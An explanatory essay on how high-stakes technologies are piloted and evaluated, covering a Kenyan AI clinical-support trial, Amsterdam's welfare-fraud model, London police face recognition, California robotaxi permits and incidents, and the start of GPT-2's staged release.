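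The trial did not show that the tool was useless either. The organisers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

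Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping to catch a heart defect. Without the tool, Njeri says, the child "would have just gone home". A child sent home with an undiagnosed heart defect might well seem fine two weeks later, and the visit would then have counted as a success in the trial.

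Reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, put this finding in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the finding comes from reading notes, the method that misled reviewers in Kano. The trial found no improvement in several more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever or treatment of high blood pressure.

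Unaddressed warnings remained a problem. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. The organisers had added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. That may be one reason better advice did not clearly improve patients' health. Another is that many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the first version in 2024 and may have kept what they learned from it.

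No serious harm was traced to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The trial was more independent than the first comparison. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis, though two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. Consent was also stricter. Each patient was asked for written consent and told that an AI tool would assist the clinician, whereas the first comparison had relied on Penda's general consent form, with an ethics committee's approval.

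### The time such trials take

Penda moved fast because one company ran all the clinics and they shared a records system. Even so, the trial was not published until June 2026, about 17 months after the second version launched.

Trials take longer in hospitals that don't share an owner. NHS England drew lessons from 13 evaluations of AI tools in Britain's health service, part of a programme that spent more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024. It advises allowing at least two years for a tool that several sites will use. Evaluators needed several months to plan the work, get approvals and sign contracts, several more to measure how each site performed before the tool arrived, and several more for staff to get used to it. Penda's results support allowing time for staff to adjust, since the effect was much weaker in the induction month than in the weeks that followed. The advice is based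 mainly on how the evaluations were planned, because only four of the 13 projects had interim results when the review took place in 2022 and 2023.

Only two of the 13 evaluations were designed as randomised trials. Most of the others compared results before and after a site adopted the tool, which let companies keep updating their products and introduce them without delay. However, other changes at a site can also affect a before-and-after comparison. One hospital trust planned to upgrade its patient record system during the evaluation, which could have altered the results whether or not the AI tool worked. Some evaluators reduced this problem by adding a similar site that didn't have the tool.

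The Penda trial also tested a model that was outdated by the time the trial was published. It used the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by July 2025 OpenAI already had models that were better at medical questions. Penda built AI Consult so that it could switch models easily. A newer model might give better advice, but clinicians could still fail to act on its warnings.

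## Two public pilots: welfare checks in Amsterdam and face recognition in London

Patients could refuse to join Penda's randomised trial, but people have less choice when a public authority tests a system on everyone who applies for welfare or walks down a shopping street. Amsterdam tested a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, found it biased, and stopped using it. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested face recognition cameras, received a highly critical independent review, and went on to use the cameras routinely.

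### How Smart Check chose whom to flag

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to prove that a city could use such an algorithm fairly. The city gave its code and results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which examined them with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their joint story is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

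Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading, flag fewer people and be right more often.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how the facts produce the score. The model did not use nationality, gender or age, though some of the 15 facts could still be correlated with them.

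The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which meant the model could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their skill. The training data was also unrepresentative, because more than half of its cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

### What the city meant by bias

Amsterdam measured bias by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, divided by the total number of people in the group. The city chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the model's first version show that other measures of bias gave different results.

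| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, a correction that closes one gap will widen another. The labels came from human judgements, so bias may account for part of the difference between the groups.

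Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, so this was a form of shadow mode. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

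To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and being worth investigating. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

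The team corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction worsened the model's bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, and that a city can't test every combination of traits.

### The live pilot

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms used by authorities, gives its dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

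Smart Check failed both of the city's tests. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The bias also returned, but it had reversed and was now in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

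The model probably flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data deserved investigation. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many cases where fewer deserve it, and the city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The bias correction may have overshot with new applicants, or chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative gap of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the rates were 33% and 27%, the relative gap would be the same, but chance would produce one at least that large only about one time in 100.

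A second silent run on new applications would probably have exposed both problems without putting anyone at risk, because neither depended on investigators acting on the flags. The city seems to have checked its correction on the same applications in which it had found the original bias, which is an easier test than using new ones.

Accounts conflict on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers. The joint story on the Pulitzer Center's site reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both may be right if staff checked the model's decisions but nobody screened a separate group of applicants in the old way. In that case, the city could count the model's mistakes but compare them only with caseworkers' earlier results,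 and the earlier applicants may have been different.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team still wanted about 12 more months of testing and repairs, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

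When the city stopped the pilot, applicants went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a decision, and that it let the city avoid an uncomfortable question. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Even so, stopping was reasonable given the city's aims. Smart Check was supposed to spare people needless investigations, but it was causing more investigations without being more accurate.

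### An objection to the purpose

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents Amsterdam's welfare recipients, had opposed the experiment from the start. The city presented its plan in the autumn of 2021. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input on the design as valuable, and the council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council called scoring every applicant "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

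The pilot could not settle this disagreement, because the council would still have objected to a model that passed both tests. The city could answer that caseworkers already screened every applicant, so the choice was between two kinds of screening. That is a fair reply to the complaint about numbers, but it assumes that applicants should be screened. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

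Better procedures might not have persuaded recipients either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### Ten deployments in London

The Met ran ten trial deployments of live face recognition between August 2016 and February 2019, at places such as the Notting Hill Carnival, a shopping centre in Stratford and central Romford. Cameras filmed people as they passed, and software compared each face with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. When the software found a match, officers compared the two pictures and decided whether to stop the person.

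Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) covers the last six of the ten deployments. The researchers had access to the control rooms, the briefings and the officers on the street. They counted 46 matches in the six deployments, out of 150 across all ten, and judged 42 of those 46 suitable for analysis.

| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
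| Officers decided that the pictures showed different people | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and an identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and an identity check confirmed the match | 8 |

The checks therefore confirmed only 8 of the 42 matches, or 19%. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that four out of five possible suspects were innocent. This overstates the result, because nobody checked the identity of the four people lost in the crowd or the 16 whose matches officers had rejected. A more reliable error rate is 64%, since 14 of the 22 people whom officers stopped were the wrong people. With so few stops, the true rate could be roughly 40% to 80%.

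### Two ways to count errors

The Met declined to use its right of reply when Fussey and Murray sent it a draft, but attacked the findings after publication. It preferred to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which gives a far lower error rate from the same events.

If the cameras scan 10,000 people, one of whom is on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 faces, it will produce about ten false alerts and at most one correct one. The error rate is 0.1% by the Met's method, but at least nine out of ten alerts are wrong. Almost any system that searches a large crowd for a few people will have this problem unless its false alerts are extremely rare.

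The Met's figure measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, and an officer can use the share of alerts that are wrong to judge how far to trust the next one. The police had good reason to cite the first figure but not to dismiss the second, since officers decide whether to stop somebody after seeing an alert.

Neither figure includes the wanted people the software missed. To estimate that number, testers need to know who is in the crowd, so the Met had a few volunteers take part in each trial. Error rates are also not enough to judge whether the cameras are worth using, because that requires a comparison with what the same officers could have achieved in some other way.

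### Research mixed with policing

The Met's stated aims included finding out when face recognition was "a viable and effective policing tactic". Fussey and Murray found that the Met had planned how to measure the software's accuracy but had no clear research plan for this broader question. The Met also changed its practice between deployments. It altered its watchlist criteria from December 2018, and at the second Romford deployment it gave some street officers handheld devices that showed the alerts. These officers often overruled colleagues in the control room who had decided against a stop. Such changes made it hard to combine the results, though they may have been sensible for an operation.

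The trials' research and policing purposes also conflicted. In research, a person who walks around the cameras is declining to take part, but officers could treat this as suspicious. They arrested some people who had avoided the cameras, for offences more minor than those that had justified the deployment. Some watchlist entries were also out of date, so officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones.

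The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises on police practice, argued that the Met could have measured basic accuracy with volunteers. Berlin's trial had used a watchlist of volunteers, and US government evaluators had tested software on live crowds without any police response, which amounts to shadow mode. The Met ran a volunteer-only trial in April 2019, after all ten public deployments. The Met's evaluators replied that this taught them little about real operations. Volunteers can't show how officers behave when a stranger might be dangerous. That is a reason to run a live trial after one with volunteers, but the Met ran its live trial first.

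The trials revealed failures, such as the outdated watchlists and the officers' readiness to stop people on weak matches, but they had no point at which anyone would use those findings to make a decision. The Biometrics Commissioner, an official who advised on police use of such technology, told Parliament in March 2019 that police tended to think of a trial as trying something out before using it operationally. In his view, a trial should end with a decision about whether the evidence justified going forward.

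### From trial to Oxford Street

The Met responded to its critics in 2019 by improving its practice and carrying on. After the ethics panel's final report, it promised to carry out the remaining recommendations by the end of July "as we continue to trial the technology", according to the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*. In October 2026 the Met's *Live Facial Recognition* page listed real-time searches for people on a watchlist among the force's typical uses of the technology.

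Another pilot has since led to a further expansion. For six months, the Met used cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In June 2026 the Met announced that it would install fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. Permanent cameras were due on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

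In Croydon, police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. Some of those arrests clearly mattered, and one led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. But the arrest count doesn't show how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or what the officers would otherwise have done with their time. The Met could find out fairly cheaply by switching the cameras on only on randomly chosen days and comparing arrests and reported crimes with those on the other days.

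The match rates from 2019 are a poor guide to the accuracy of the cameras now in use, because they describe software that is at least seven years old, and Fussey and Murray noted even then that performance varied greatly between algorithms. Mistakes still happen, though. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, police in central London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. They threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints. Human review is weakest in a case like this, because two people whom the software confuses may also look alike to an officer.

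Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. Fussey and Murray had thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the original trials unlawful, but this case concerned a policy the Met adopted in September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld that policy in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They rejected the argument that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered. The judges were not asked whether the cameras reduce crime enough to justify scanning everyone,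 so their ruling can't take the place of a trial result.

Parliament has yet to decide either. The government plans to regulate face recognition through a Police Reform Bill, but had not put it before Parliament by mid-November 2026. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament decides. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep up with criminals, as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

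### Why only one pilot ended

Amsterdam had said that Smart Check should be less biased and more accurate than caseworkers, and had measured the caseworkers' bias beforehand. The pilot's results could therefore be checked against a clear standard, and even people who wanted to continue could see that the model had failed. The Met asked when face recognition was a useful tactic, a question so broad that almost any arrest could count in favour of the technology.

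But criteria alone do not explain the outcome. Amsterdam had no proper stage gate. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city promised only to decide after the pilot whether the new method was "better for Amsterdam citizens". It could have continued, and its own team proposed a way to do so. The Met also had standards. Its evaluators worked from published guidance on testing biometric systems, which covered how to measure performance but did not specify who should act on the result.

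The people in charge also faced different pressures. Groot Wassink had to defend the pilot to a city council, in a country where a biased algorithm had recently helped bring down the government. He gained little by continuing, and the caseworkers were still there to take over. The Met ran and judged its own trials, and it stood to gain from the technology. Each arrest gave it a success to announce, while the harm fell on a few people stopped by mistake and, to a lesser degree, on everyone whose face the cameras scanned. The ethics panel could only advise. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose code of practice covered the technology, could not penalise a force that ignored the code. The commissioner published a process for such pilots in March 2019, a month after the tenth deployment.

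If the Met had published a pass mark, it would have found it harder to treat a poor result as a reason for more trials. For example, it might have promised to stop if officers detained more innocent people than wanted ones. The six observed deployments would have failed that test, because officers detained 14 innocent people and 8 wanted ones. But the Met could easily have dropped the rule unless somebody outside the force could enforce it. The planned legislation could create such a body. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the government's plan for a new regulator with powers to enforce compliance, but adds that the government has not explained who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works.

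## Robotaxis on public roads

California's regulators can halt a trial of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, whereas London's ethics panel could only advise the police. Companies in California need a new permit for each step towards a public service, and the state can later suspend or narrow that permit. It suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and narrowed Waymo's in November 2026.

### California's ladder of permits

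California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced rules in September 2014 for testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over. In April 2018 it added permits for driverless testing and for deployment, meaning use by the public (PropertyCasualty360, 2018). A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

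| Permit | Who is in the car | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a safety driver | A trained test driver | Insurance and a training programme |
| DMV: driverless testing | No driver, but staff can contact the car remotely | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver |
| DMV: deployment | Members of the public | 50,000 miles of driverless testing |
| CPUC: passenger service | Passengers | The matching DMV permit and, to charge fares, a passenger safety plan |

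The mileage figures come from rules the DMV approved in April 2026. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each phase. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

The safety case has to provide most of the evidence that a robotaxi is safe, because 50,000 test miles reveal little about injuries. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, according to the company's benchmark. A robotaxi that had injury crashes five times as often would have about a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. The test miles are better at exposing frequent errors, such as stopping for no reason.

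Where test miles are driven matters as well as how many there are. A driverless permit covers only a named area and set of conditions, known as the operational design domain. A draft of the new rules from the California DMV (2025) let companies count some miles from other states if they supplied crash reports, but required a minimum number of miles within the intended domain in California.

Companies with testing permits have had to report every crash and every disengagement, meaning each time the car leaves automated mode. Disengagement counts are hard to compare, because a company can lower its count by choosing easy roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Under the older rules, companies with deployment permits had to report neither, according to a summary by San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA. California therefore asked for less evidence just as more people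 were exposed to the cars. A federal order partly filled the gap in 2021 by requiring crash reports from all operators of automated vehicles.

The 2026 rules also set a time limit for answering calls from emergency crews and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, as Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports. The citations may be useful evidence because they come from outside the company.

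### The Cruise collision

By 2023 Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, both had driverless services in San Francisco. On 10 August that year the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Until then Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city. City officials had objected that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines.

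About a week after the CPUC removed most of the limits on the service, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV restored some limits by asking Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. If the CPUC had extended the hours and the area separately, with a review between them, the two agencies might have agreed on what evidence each step needed to produce.

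On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise said its car could not have avoided the collision. The car stopped, but its software had classed the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. The car then pulled forward to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour and causing serious injuries.

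Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision, and the city had complained about robotaxis blocking the road. In this crash it was a terrible response, because a person was under the car. Hardly any test programme would include a pedestrian thrown in front of the robotaxi by another vehicle, but this one case was enough to show that the software's response after a crash needed changing. Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November to change it.

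### What Cruise told its regulators

The reporting failure began the next morning, when some Cruise employees who already knew about the dragging did not tell the colleagues who were due to brief officials. Those colleagues found out while showing the video, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), which draws on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired.

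According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that Cruise meant to play the whole video at each meeting but never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". InsideEVs reported that connection faults prevented, or may have prevented, officials from seeing the whole accident clearly in all but one of the first day's meetings. The DMV later said that it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed.

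The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, required a description of events before, during and after the crash. The Justice Department found that Cruise's written report left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the accident.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city, and its chief executive resigned (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's approach "passive, nontransparent", but did not find that the company had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department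 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A software update could stop cars from pulling over after such a collision, but it could not make Cruise's reports reliable. The regulators relied on Cruise to tell them what its cars had done, so once the company had left out its worst event, every earlier report of an uneventful week became less convincing. A requirement to send the raw recording automatically after any injury would have made the regulators less dependent on a company's judgement about what to disclose and on whether its internet connection worked.

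### The 275-million-mile problem

Even honest reports can't show that a small fleet rarely kills people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, worked out the distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the human death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of uses:

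n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death, or about 275 million miles, to show that robotaxis were no more dangerous than human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 578 million. Showing that robotaxis were 20% safer than people would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public used the cars.

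Waymo has now driven about that far, mostly by giving rides to the public. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drive millions of miles a week, so the total must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

This does not show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but human death rates also include crashes that a driver did nothing to cause, so a fair comparison has to count it. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have one death or none over that distance about 21% of the time. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, whereas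 most of Waymo's miles are on city streets. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### Waymo's injury record

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. The expected numbers below are estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance, based on Waymo's human benchmark.

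| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these gaps. The 95% confidence interval for three serious crashes extends to about nine, still far below 58. The reduction in injury crashes between vehicles is largest at junctions (96%) and smallest for front-to-rear collisions (48%), which now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

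The benchmark uses police records of crashes on non-freeway roads in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people never report roughly a third of injury crashes, but it makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Leaving those rates uncorrected probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison, since it must report all such crashes.

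One criticism of the comparison is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars, so beating it is easier than beating a sober person in a new car. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and cites insurance data in which it also had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, and the figures pool many versions of the software, so the good record of earlier versions could mask a new fault.

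*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. This can lower the injury count, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But an empty car's airbags still go off in a serious collision, and crashes that set off airbags fell as steeply as injuries, so empty cars can't account for most of the improvement.

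An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, published a more independent check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

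The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the IIHS also counted crashes that hurt nobody. Waymo's adjustment for busy districts, where people crash more, may also widen the gap between the two San Francisco figures.

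Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers also counted 50 comparable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either. Anyone comparing robotaxi companies therefore has a good crash rate for Waymo, which chose to publish its mileage, and no rate for the others. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. In October 2026, Waymo was reported to be planning a fleet of 20,000, about five times its current size.

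### School buses

Waymo's crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing such buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases.

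Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and nobody has published a comparison of the rates. But a robotaxi company can correct every car at once, which should be an advantage. Waymo said it had installed a correction across the affected fleet by mid-November 2025, and it filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Most of the reported incidents happened after the installation. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

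A repair needs a stage gate as much as a new product does. Waymo treated the remedy as complete once every car had the new software, but installing the software doesn't show that it works. By the rule of three, if the old software illegally passed one in every 1,000 stopped buses, the fleet would have to encounter about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show that the rate had fallen. A company could count these encounters from its own recordings and send the results to the regulator.

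### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived together and created a backlog, which left cars waiting in the road.

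Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and each car sends one every ten minutes during a power cut. With 100 cars, ten requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. With 800 cars, 80 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 60 every minute. A pilot trial with 100 cars could go through a dozen power cuts without revealing that a larger fleet would overload the staff.

Mileage calculations also assume that failures are independent, but here one event stopped many cars at once, when emergency crews needed clear streets. State regulators looked into the stoppage, and Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks at junctions where the lights have failed.

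### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway service. It issued a recall in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Its filing described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

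On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier restrictions and corrections had not stopped the incidents.

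Waymo then also halted freeway rides in its other markets and filed two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision and concerns cars that fail to respond properly when police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles.

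The DMV used its permit stages well here. It moved only Waymo's freeway driving back to the first stage, testing with trained staff at the wheel, whereas it had ended Cruise's whole service. Waymo's driverless cars can still use ordinary streets. To regain driverless access to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not announced what success rate would count as reliable, or over how many encounters. Without such a figure, it may accept another fix because it looks promising, as regulators did after the incidents in May.

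Restrictions can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites RAND research which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. On city streets, Waymo's cars are already much safer than human drivers. The argument does not yet extend to freeways, where higher speeds make a single mistake more dangerous. The closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to include freeways in its safety comparison.

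## Limited releases of language models, from GPT-2 to 2026

California requires a new permit for each step towards a public robotaxi service, but developers of language models have mostly chosen their own steps. OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs. It published a small version in February and held back the full one because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news.

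### GPT-2's four releases

Over the next nine months OpenAI published three larger versions. The last, which Synced (2019) dates to 5 November, was the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from these three versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
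| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

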